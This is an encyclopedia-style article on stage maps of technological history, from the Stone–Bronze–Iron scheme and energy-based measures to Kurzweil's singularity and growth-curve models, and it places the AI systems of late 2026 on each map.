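# Stages of technological development and the place of current AI systems in them

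## What a stage map of technology is

A stage map of technology divides technological history into ordered stages by some chosen measure. The most familiar one, the sequence of Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, sorts the human past by the material of its tools. Other maps go by the energy a society uses, how fast the world economy grows, waves of investment, or how far a new invention has spread. In recent years people have also used such maps to place artificial intelligence (AI). Depending on the map, AI may look like one more product of the computer age, the start of a new stage, or something without precedent in the older stages.

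### Measure, boundaries and mechanism

Anyone who draws a stage map has to decide what to measure, where to put the boundaries, and what carries a society across them.

Choosing a measure includes choosing a scale, and the scale alone can change the impression a map leaves. Max Roser's timeline in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) places inventions by date, starting with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Roser drew the early part as a spiral, with 200,000 years to a turn, so that twelve turns separate the first tools from the control of fire. He unrolled the spiral for the last 12,000 years and stretched the line again from 1800 to make room. On this chart, the inventions get closer together toward the present. An appendix shows the same dates on an ordinary linear scale, where almost the whole line is empty and nearly all the inventions sit at the far right.

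Someone has to choose where to divide a list of dates into stages. When the stages are based on a numerical measure, the boundaries usually go where its pattern of change shifts. For example, the economist Robin Hanson puts his where the world economy began to double much faster. Carlota Perez, who studies technology and economic development, by contrast puts hers where a new cluster of technologies, industries and infrastructure took hold. Identifying a shift in a number's pattern requires a standard of comparison. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) asked whether the world economy has grown exponentially with occasional jumps in the rate, or along a single curve that keeps steepening.

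Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plainer companion essay, plotted gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A curve whose growth rate rises over time fits this record well, while an exponential fits it badly. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from the better-fitting curve. To test these deviations, Roodman fitted the curve, with random shocks added, to the data before a given date, simulated many continuations, and checked where the next actual figure fell among them. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the nineteenth century looks like a break even against a model that already allows for accelerating growth.

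Stage maps omit the mechanism more often than any other part. Roser's timeline works well without one, but anyone extending a map beyond the present needs a mechanism, or at least some reason to think that whatever moved earlier societies along is still at work. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about AI's long-run effects mostly disagree about this mechanism, meaning how technological change works over long periods, and much less about the AI systems themselves.

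One chart can easily mix a description of the past, a theory that explains it, and a forecast. Roodman's essay separates them. The description is a steepening curve of economic output. The theory is an economic model in which people reinvest part of their output in labour, equipment, skills and technology, so a larger economy invents faster. Extending the curve gives a forecast of infinite output around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman does not believe this forecast, since infinite output is impossible, and he takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable. When he added natural resources to the model and let the economy use them up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

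### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Most of the numerical maps are based on one of three curves. Below, y is the quantity of interest, y0 is its starting value, t is time, and dy/dt is the speed at which y grows.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate:

dy/dt = s·y, which gives y = y0·e^(s·t)

The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is then ln 2/s, or about 0.69/s, whatever the quantity's size. At 7% a year it is about ten years. Early human population roughly followed this curve. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), fitted a growth rate of 1/2,800 a year to the period from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, or a doubling about every 1,900 years. If that pace had continued, about 0.2 billion people would be alive today instead of about 8 billion.

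Logistic growth, the usual form of the S-curve, starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling L:

dy/dt = s·y·(1 − y/L), which gives y = L/(1 + e^(−s·(t − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, when y reaches half the ceiling and growth stops speeding up. While y is small, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is practically exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket and growth both go to zero. With a ceiling of 1,000 and an initial rate of 10% a year, the actual rate is 9% when y is 100, 5% at 500 and 1% at 900.

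In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the level reached:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B greater than 0

The solution is y = (y0^(−B) − B·s·t)^(−1/B), which goes to infinity at a finite time, t = 1/(B·s·y0^B). With B = 1, s = 0.05 a year and y0 = 1, that time is 20 years. The quantity reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 15 and 8 after 17.5, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

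World population came close to this pattern between about 1800 and 2000. Yakovenko fitted it as roughly 263 billion divided by the number of years remaining until 2030. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had found nearly the same curve in 1960 and announced, partly as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko's formula gives about 38 billion people for 2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion. The formula described two centuries of growth well but was useless as a forecast, because growth had begun to slow well before 2030.

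Roodman uses a small example to explain why growth could be hyperbolic. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each of the four gains four units in the next generation, going from 2 to 6. Tripling labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36. A generation later, the same arithmetic gives an output of 1,764.

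If reinvestment ran continuously instead of in generation-long steps, output in this example would follow dy/dt = 2·y^1.5. With s = 2, B = 0.5 and y0 = 1, the formula above shows that output would become infinite at the end of the first generation. In steps, output gets very large but stays finite. Roodman makes the same point about real economies, where output stays finite because people take time to adopt inventions.

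An S-curve poses a different problem, which is that it is hard to recognise early. The exponential it began as is E = L·e^(s·(t − m)). Suppose y has reached a fraction f of its ceiling. The logistic formula then gives e^(s·(t − m)) = f/(1 − f), so E = y/(1 − f), or y = (1 − f)·E. In other words, at a fraction f of the ceiling the S-curve lies only a fraction f below the exponential. Here is a quantity that starts near 1 and at first doubles every year:

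| Year | Exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 89% |

When the quantity is at 10% of its ceiling, the gap is 10%, which noisy measurements can easily hide. About three years later, the quantity has already reached half its ceiling.

Fitting a curve by computer does not solve this problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data carry plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint. It also constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceilings, so even unlimited, perfect data from below that level could not distinguish one ceiling from another. The paper finds that, in practice, forecasters tend to put the midpoint close to the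 present. People have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections; a year later the count was at least ten times that.

The ceiling can also come out too low in calmer subjects. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis, who has long disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology as a whole advances exponentially, fitted an S-curve to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72%. Fisher and Severini note that use in the United States was around 92% by early 2025 and still rising.

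### The AI systems of December 2026

The AI systems to be placed on these maps are frontier models, the most capable models existing at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Training sets those values. The network first learns to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), especially on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. An agent is a model with added software that lets it use tools and work in a loop, taking a step, looking at the result and choosing the next step. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day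 or more. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

The figure of a day or more is a time horizon, a measure used by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR gives agents software tasks that skilled people have also been timed on. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The agent is typically several times faster. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In November 2026 METR published new measurements using much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth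 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

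METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with those OpenAI and Google observe internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff found none of them useful. So "a day or more" is fair for well-specified software work with a checkable result, but too generous for a lot of other work.

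One S-curve fitted to this record has already proved wrong. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling had to be about twice the June 2025 horizon. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released two months later, at 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of under five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon reached a working week in November.

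Ge and colleagues offered the curve as a warning about fragile forecasts, not as a forecast, and they are still right that the data alone cannot rule out a later levelling-off. They also drew the boundary differently, replacing the single trend with two technologies, basic training and the newer training in step-by-step reasoning. They gave each its own S-curve and multiplied the two. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one bends, after which growth continues only if there is another breakthrough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* argues for keeping the exponential because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

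The main stage maps put these systems in rather different places:

| Map | Measure | Place of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ages of materials | Main material of tools | No stage of its own |
| Ages of energy | Power a civilisation uses | A new consumer of electricity |
| Ages of information | How people record and pass on knowledge | Newest step, after computers and networks |
| Stages of human maturity | Power compared with the ability to handle it | Adolescence |
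| Kurzweil's accelerating returns | Pace of successive innovations | About two decades before humans and machines merge |
| Hanson's growth modes | Doubling time of the world economy | Still in the industrial mode; may start the next |
| Perez's technological revolutions | Clusters of technologies and the investment behind them | Late in the computer revolution, or early in a new one |
| General-purpose technologies | Spread across the economy, and further inventions prompted | Widely used, early in its economic effects |
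| Capability scales | Performance compared with skilled people | Ahead on many checkable tasks, behind on judgment |
| Hardware compared with the brain | Calculations per second and per unit of energy | Ahead on raw speed by common estimates, behind on energy |

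## Ages named after materials, energy, information and human maturity

The simplest schemes name each age of technological development after one thing, such as the material people make tools from or the energy they control. People still use these schemes to place AI, although most were designed for other purposes.

### Stone, bronze and iron

Christian Jürgensen Thomsen, a Copenhagen merchant's son with no academic training, took charge of Denmark's royal collection of antiquities in 1816 and had to decide how to arrange it. Scandinavia has no reliable written sources from before the ninth century, so he had to rely almost entirely on the objects themselves. He grouped them by material, form and everyday use, and looked for gradual changes in how people had made them. According to Linda Hall Library's *Christian Thomsen* (2021), the way the objects were made suggested that the iron ones were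 the most recent and the stone ones the oldest. Thomsen was the first to arrange a museum by the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, though the names already existed.

The result was a history of craftsmanship that included little about what people believed. Eskildsen (2019), in *Christian Jürgensen Thomsen (1788–1865)*, gives the example of the Golden Horns of Gallehus, richly ornamented fifth-century treasures that Danish Romantics adored. Thomsen classed them as household tools, alongside drinks containers. A curator using his method today would put an AI chip beside the processor from an office computer, since both are mostly silicon. AI would get no age of its own in this scheme, because the model itself is a very long list of numbers and could not be shelved by material.

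Thomsen also displayed objects from the South Pacific next to prehistoric Scandinavian ones, guessing that Stone Age Scandinavians had resembled peoples still living elsewhere. That step turned a shelving scheme into a ladder for all of humanity. The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan added more rungs in 1877. Morgan, in *Ancient Society*, objected that people kept using stone tools long after they had iron, and that bronze was too minor to start a period. He proposed seven periods:

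| Period | What opens it |
| --- | --- |
| Lower savagery | The beginnings of humankind |
| Middle savagery | Eating fish, using fire |
| Upper savagery | Bow and arrow |
| Lower barbarism | Pottery |
| Middle barbarism | Domestic animals; in the Americas, irrigated crops and building in adobe brick and stone |
| Upper barbarism | Iron smelting |
| Civilisation | A phonetic alphabet and written records |

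Morgan's placements show the problem with ranking every society on one ladder. He put the Aztecs in middle barbarism because they did not smelt iron, but he put the ancient Britons there too, although they had iron. He explained that the Britons owed their arts to more advanced neighbours and that their domestic institutions lagged behind. That may well be true, but it means he was not really measuring iron. He put most Polynesians, who lacked the bow and pottery, three rungs lower, though they had found and settled islands across the Pacific. The idea of a single ladder also did harm. Eskildsen describes how many of Thomsen's contemporaries took his scheme as scientific support for racist and colonial ideas, although Thomsen attached no racial meaning to it.

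In Morgan's partial defence, he called the pottery line "necessarily arbitrary", expected exceptions, and offered the periods as provisional. A more modest scheme that orders inventions only by which others they require is easier to defend. Smelting iron requires control of fire, for example, and training a frontier model requires electricity. Such a scheme doesn't rank peoples, and it allows for a society adopting a late invention from its neighbours, as the Britons did.

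### Energy

Leslie White, an American anthropologist who admired Morgan, wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's choice of inventions. In 1943 he proposed a law that culture advances as people harness more energy per head or use it more efficiently. He later wrote this as C = E × T, where C is the level of culture, E the energy harnessed per head per year, and T the efficiency of the tools that use it. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe had moved in this direction in the 1930s, but the encyclopedia article *Culture and Energy Usage* credits White with the first full energy theory of cultural evolution in the social sciences.

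Figures for the twentieth century roughly illustrate the law. Energy use per head rose four- or fivefold, according to The Globalist. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, puts the average efficiency of world energy use at no more than 20% in 1900 and 50% in 2015. Multiplying the two increases gives at least a tenfold rise in White's C. However, C has no unit of its own, so it is hard to say what exactly rose tenfold.

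The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins told White that the law fails at the first big step, the start of farming. Early farmers still did most of their mechanical work with their own bodies, so energy per head was about the same as in the Old Stone Age. A defender of the law can instead count total energy, which rose because farming supported far more people.

Total power is what the Kardashev scale measures. The Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964, partly to work out what sort of civilisation could send large amounts of information across the galaxy. His Type I was simply the Earth of 1964. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III that of its galaxy. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan spaced the types evenly and allowed decimals, and later writers turned his version into a formula:

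K = (log10 P − 6)/10

P is power in watts. Type 1 corresponds to 10^16 W and Type 2 to 10^26 W, so each whole step is a ten-billionfold increase in power.

The world's primary energy supply, meaning energy before people convert it into electricity or motion, reached 600 exajoules in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. An exajoule is 10^18 joules. Dividing by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives 1.9 × 10^13 W. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so K is 0.73. Energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, raising K by 0.15 from 0.58.

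AI's part in this is tiny. AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average of 17.7 gigawatts (GW) over the year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and Anthropic use, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. That put it ahead of Colossus 2, the largest site in September, at about 946 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) gives a forecast of 565 terawatt-hours for data centres of every kind in 2026.

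| | Power | Share of 1.9 × 10^13 W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, at capacity | 0.95 GW | 0.005% |
| New Carlisle, at capacity | 1.04 GW | 0.005% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 average | 17.7 GW | 0.09% |
| All AI chips sold through 2025, at full load | 30 GW | 0.16% |
| All data centres, 2026 forecast | 64 GW | 0.34% |

The shares would be a few times higher, but still small, if the comparison included the heat that fuel-burning power stations waste. Switching off every AI-focused data centre would lower K by about 0.00004.

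AI would have to use about 280 times as much power as it did in 2025 to add even 0.01 to K. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. At that pace, a 280-fold increase would take 14 years. The agency expects only a tripling by 2030, because chips, grid connections and other supplies are short. However, Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if current trends continue, American AI data centres alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, about half a percent of the power the world uses now.

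AI could also raise K indirectly, through economic growth. The IEA estimates that this growth would increase world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, which would add less than 0.002 to K. White's law has a second factor, efficiency, that might reflect AI's effect. By 2035, known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy consumption if people overcome the barriers to adopting it. But the rise in efficiency from 20% to 50% was much larger and happened mostly without AI.

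So either AI is a minor development or energy use is a poor measure of it. Independent evidence suggests that energy use has become a less reliable guide to development in general. According to Rice University, world energy use has grown sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold since the first edition of the annual review that gave the 600-exajoule figure. Each unit of energy now corresponds to more than twice as much economic output. World totals also don't show differences between countries. Data centres of all kinds use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland, compared with 1.5% worldwide.

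Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* takes this objection further. Elon Musk has said he wants humanity to reach at least Type II, which would take about five trillion times the power it uses today. The article calls the scale a crude guide that leaves out art, society and people's understanding of themselves, and says it makes a bad goal. The best defence of the scale is that Kardashev was asking what a civilisation could transmit, and power is the right variable for that question. Power is also a number that anyone can check, unlike "level of culture".

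### Information and intelligence

Morgan's last boundary, writing, was already about information. In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), the sociologist Daniel Bell drew a new one. He divided societies into pre-industrial, where most people work to obtain food and raw materials; industrial, where most make goods; and post-industrial, where most provide services and innovation depends on theoretical knowledge. The writer Alvin Toffler gave a similar account to a much larger audience in *The Third Wave* (1980), with waves of agriculture, industry and information. Toffler's waves overlap, and one country can be going through all three at once, so his scheme avoids many of the problems with Morgan's.

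AI fits Bell's scheme, in which one mark of a post-industrial society was "intellectual technology", the use of algorithms in place of intuitive judgment. On this reading, AI continues the information age. It runs on the same kinds of chips and networks as earlier computing, and most of what it produces is text, code and images.

The case for a new age starts from a limit of older information technologies such as printing presses and databases, which store and copy knowledge but leave people to come up with it. In a timeline essay for Our World in Data, Roser points out that intelligence drives innovation, so machines that supply it could speed up every other technology and perhaps compress decades of change into a year.

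Bell's account suggests a way to decide between the two. He expected scientists, engineers and other professionals to gain influence because they produce the knowledge that the economy depends on. If AI produced most of that knowledge, the economy would still depend on information, but these professionals would no longer have the role Bell gave them, and "information age" would be a poor name for the period. By December 2026 agents were doing a lot of well-specified software work while people still chose most of the problems, which looks like the information age, possibly near its end.

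Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named the next age in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age". He goes from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, in a line that the technology writer Siegler repeats, and then to the Intelligence Age, skipping the information age. These ages are named after a material, a way of getting food, a way of making goods and a mental ability, so the basis for the name changes at every step. Altman thought superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible within "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Three thousand days from the essay's publication is December 2032.

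Mauritius Times' *The Intelligence Age* calls this story "seductively simple": human intelligence brought progress, so more intelligence must bring more. The idea is also old. In the 1820s Charles Babbage watched steam engines transform physical labour and began to imagine machines that would do the same for mental labour. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Altman's essay is partly a statement about his business and its investors. That seems fair, since his company sells the intelligence he names the age after.

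A more general problem is that people who name an age in advance can't know how it will turn out, as Thomsen could with his. In the 1940s and 1950s people announced an Atomic Age and a Space Age, but hardly anyone today would say they live in either. An early label can still be useful if it comes with a prediction. Bell subtitled his book "A Venture in Social Forecasting", and services did come to dominate employment in rich countries, much as he expected. The name "Intelligence Age" can't be tested this way, but Altman's estimate of a few thousand days can.

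### Tools and the people who use them

In *Technics and Civilization* (1934), the American critic Lewis Mumford divided the history of technology into three phases: the eotechnic, based on water and wood, the paleotechnic, based on coal and iron, and the neotechnic, based on electricity and alloys. He defined the phases by materials and energy but judged each by the life it gave people, and he condemned the mines and factory towns of the coal age. He also thought the clock mattered more to modern industry than the steam engine, because it got people used to living by measured time. AI runs on electricity, so by power supply it is plainly neotechnic. Mumford's other concern, the habits people learn from using a machine, is more interesting to apply to AI, and those habits can't be worked out from its power supply.

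Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, defines stages by how a tool stands between a person and the world, rather than by materials or energy. The approach draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience as people live it. First-stage tools extend the body. A dentist using a probe, for example, feels the tooth at the tip and hardly notices the handle. Second-stage tools, such as levers and pulleys, redirect a person's strength, and third-stage machines, such as cranes, add a power source. An experienced crane operator still attends to the load and forgets the controls. Fourth-stage machines, which include industrial robots and older AI that followed human-written rules, have control logic of their own. Engineers can trace each action of such a machine to a rule, and if it goes wrong they can stop it and find the fault.

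Neural networks make up the fifth stage, so the boundary divides what people call AI. They are placed there because they are opaque. A large network has so many connections that nobody can fully reconstruct why it gave a particular answer. Vacura compares it to a dog, which people breed and train for their own purposes but never completely control.

This is the clearest argument on any of these maps for giving current AI its own stage, but it is weakened by the fact that opacity depends partly on what researchers know. If they learned to read networks well enough, the same systems would move back toward the fourth stage without anyone changing them. The paper also overstates its case at the end by calling these systems "fully unpredictable", after accepting earlier that people can predict them probabilistically.

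The sixth stage is artificial consciousness, meaning technology that has experiences. Vacura calls it speculative and a limiting case, and notes that some philosophers doubt that anything non-biological could be conscious. The stage is mainly useful for separating what a system can do from whether it has experiences. A system can act on its own, surprise its makers and outperform people at most tasks without experiencing anything, so none of those things would put it in stage six.

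### Adolescence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares humanity's position to adolescence in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published in January 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He recalls a scene from *Contact*, the film of Sagan's novel, about asking an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He thinks humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Adulthood would mean having dealt with the risks and using powerful AI with skill and compassion.

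This scheme compares how much power people have with how well their institutions can handle it. It therefore covers a danger that the others leave out, since a society can advance on every other scale here and still wreck itself. But nobody has a unit for maturity, so there is no equivalent of K to calculate. The comparison to adolescence may also be too comforting. Most adolescents grow up without having to do anything clever, and they have older people around who have been through it. Humanity has no such example, which is why Amodei wishes he had the aliens' answer.

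Sagan worried about technological adolescence with nuclear weapons in mind. By his reckoning it began around 1945, so AI would be a second danger in the same stage.

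## Is acceleration a law of technological history?

On most stage maps, the later stages are shorter. The Stone Age lasted more than three million years, the Bronze and Iron Ages a few thousand, and Toffler's industrial wave a few centuries. Several writers have treated this shortening as a law that would let them predict when the next stage will begin.

### From coal to the singularity

In an early attempt to show that progress accelerates, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured it by coal in *A Law of Acceleration*. The useful power from the world's coal output doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power by 1900. Adams checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that figure for each of the seven decades back to 1835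 gives 234 horsepower, which he thought close enough.

Henry Adams had no figures for the period before about 1820. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, extended it back to 1400 "to save trouble", and left statisticians to correct it. His law of acceleration therefore rested on about sixty years of coal data.

By 1909 Adams was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025, as Fisher and Severini recount. He got his dates from a rule that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 2000, the next would last √400, or 20 years, and the one after that √20, or about 4.5 years, ending in 2025. But the result depends on the unit of time, and the same calculation in months ends in 2006.

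The coal trend didn't last either. If useful power had doubled every ten years from 1900 to 2025, it would have grown almost 6,000-fold, but world energy use has grown only about thirtyfold since 1800. Adams had considered that the trend might end, remarking that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it would reach its limits of growth.

The word "singularity" came later. In mathematics it can mean a point where a function goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

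Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, took up the word "singularity" in a 1983 article and a 1993 paper for NASA. Unlike Adams, he proposed a specific mechanism. Once people build machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines can design still better ones, which can speed up the research further. The statistician I. J. Good had called this an intelligence explosion in 1965. Vinge also expected competition to keep people building, because being first would be so valuable. He said he would be surprised if machines surpassed human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030.

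*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) identifies three ideas that careful accounts of the singularity share: acceleration, a break with the past, and superintelligence. These don't have to occur together. Vinge's mechanism requires computers to keep improving until they pass human ability, but it doesn't require the rest of technological history to have accelerated. So the arrival of superintelligence would not, by itself, show that Adams was right about acceleration.

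### Kurzweil's epochs and dates

Ray Kurzweil extended the claim to the whole universe. He set out his "law of accelerating returns" in an essay of that name (2001), then built a stage map on it. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides history into six epochs, each of which uses the previous epoch's ways of processing information to create the next:

| Epoch | Where the information is |
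| --- | --- |
| Physics and chemistry | Structure of atoms |
| Biology | DNA |
| Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| Technology | Hardware and software |
| Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined |
| The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

The AI systems of December 2026 belong to Kurzweil's fourth epoch. The fifth begins with the Singularity, when he expects change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He does not expect anything to become infinite. In a 2006 reply to a critic, he compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders can hardly see past.

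Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to each advance providing better tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time he wrote his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), computers were working out many details of their successors' designs. He estimates that the pace of technical change doubles every decade. Counting each decade of the twenty-first century at the pace reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If the pace is instead treated as rising smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years.

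His argument for a predictable future has four steps:

1. Each technology follows an S-curve.
2. A successor then takes over, starting from what the earlier technology built.
3. The envelope, meaning the overall curve that the successive S-curves trace, is therefore exponential.
4. Machine intelligence therefore arrives at a date that people can calculate.

Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, conversing so well that judges cannot tell them from people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The publisher of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* traces the 2029 forecast to his books of 1999 and 2005. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

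As of late 2026, that date looks reasonable for work done on a computer, given how quickly time horizons are growing. "Everything" is a much higher standard because it includes physical work and research judgment, and METR's findings on research judgment were much less encouraging.

Other parts of Kurzweil's 2005 timetable have been less accurate. He expected researchers to understand every region of the brain in detail within two decades and to use that knowledge to build machine intelligence. Neuroscientists are still far from this, and developers trained frontier models mainly on text instead. He also expected drugs within five to ten years that would let people eat freely without gaining weight, and devices in the 2020s that could make almost any product from cheap raw materials, but neither exists. If AI does reach human level in 2029, that will be good evidence for his view of computing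 but much weaker evidence for a law covering all technology. His 2045 date is more doubtful, because the merger relies on billions of tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels.

### What the S-curves add up to

Few people dispute that individual technologies level off. A successor often builds on what came before, but a technology doesn't have to have one. Modis (2012) points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that people stopped asking for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators.

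Even an unbroken line of successors need not produce an exponential. Suppose a new technology takes over every ten years. The envelope depends on how much each one adds to the total:

| Each new technology | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds the same amount | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Straight line |
| Doubles the total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Exponential |
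| Adds half as much as the last one did | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | Levels off at 2 |

In all three cases, S-curves build on earlier S-curves. Kurzweil needs the doubling case, so he has to show from the historical record that successive gains double.

Modis replies that the envelope is itself an S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the bursts fit inside one larger S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will eventually level off, but expects this to happen long after the Singularity. The two therefore disagree mainly about how high the curve will rise before it levels off.

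Modis estimates the ceiling with a rule of thumb. He argues that a growth process can't seriously affect society until it reaches about 10% of its final size, so a trend that already does can grow only about tenfold more. AI makes this look doubtful. Hundreds of public figures were already warning about AI in 2023, yet the longest time horizon grew about 600-fold between GPT-4's release that year and November 2026. Modis could answer that AI was not yet seriously affecting society in 2023, but then it is hard to see how anyone could apply the rule before knowing the outcome.

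His own ceilings have not held up well. American internet use has long since passed the ceiling he fitted in 2005. He also expected use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33%, though he thought a new S-curve could begin after a decade or so of slow growth. Allowing for a new curve is sensible, but a forecaster who can add one whenever growth passes the ceiling has nearly accepted Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves.

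*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of S-curves to the number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this fit, the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and fades around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. A forecast of how many notable systems people will build is a weak guide to how capable those systems will be, and one very capable system could matter more than a hundred weaker ones.

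### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration across all of history is a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The points fall roughly on a straight line.

The way people compile lists could produce that line without any acceleration. Take four events:

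| Years ago | Years until the next event |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | – |

Each gap is 90% of the event's age, so the points lie exactly on a straight line. Suppose important events really happened at a steady rate of one every 10,000 years. About 900 would fall between ten million and one million years ago, 90 in the next period and 9 in the one after that. A compiler who kept just one from each period would get the same straight line. Compilers might well do something like this, because recent events leave more records and matter more to people alive today.

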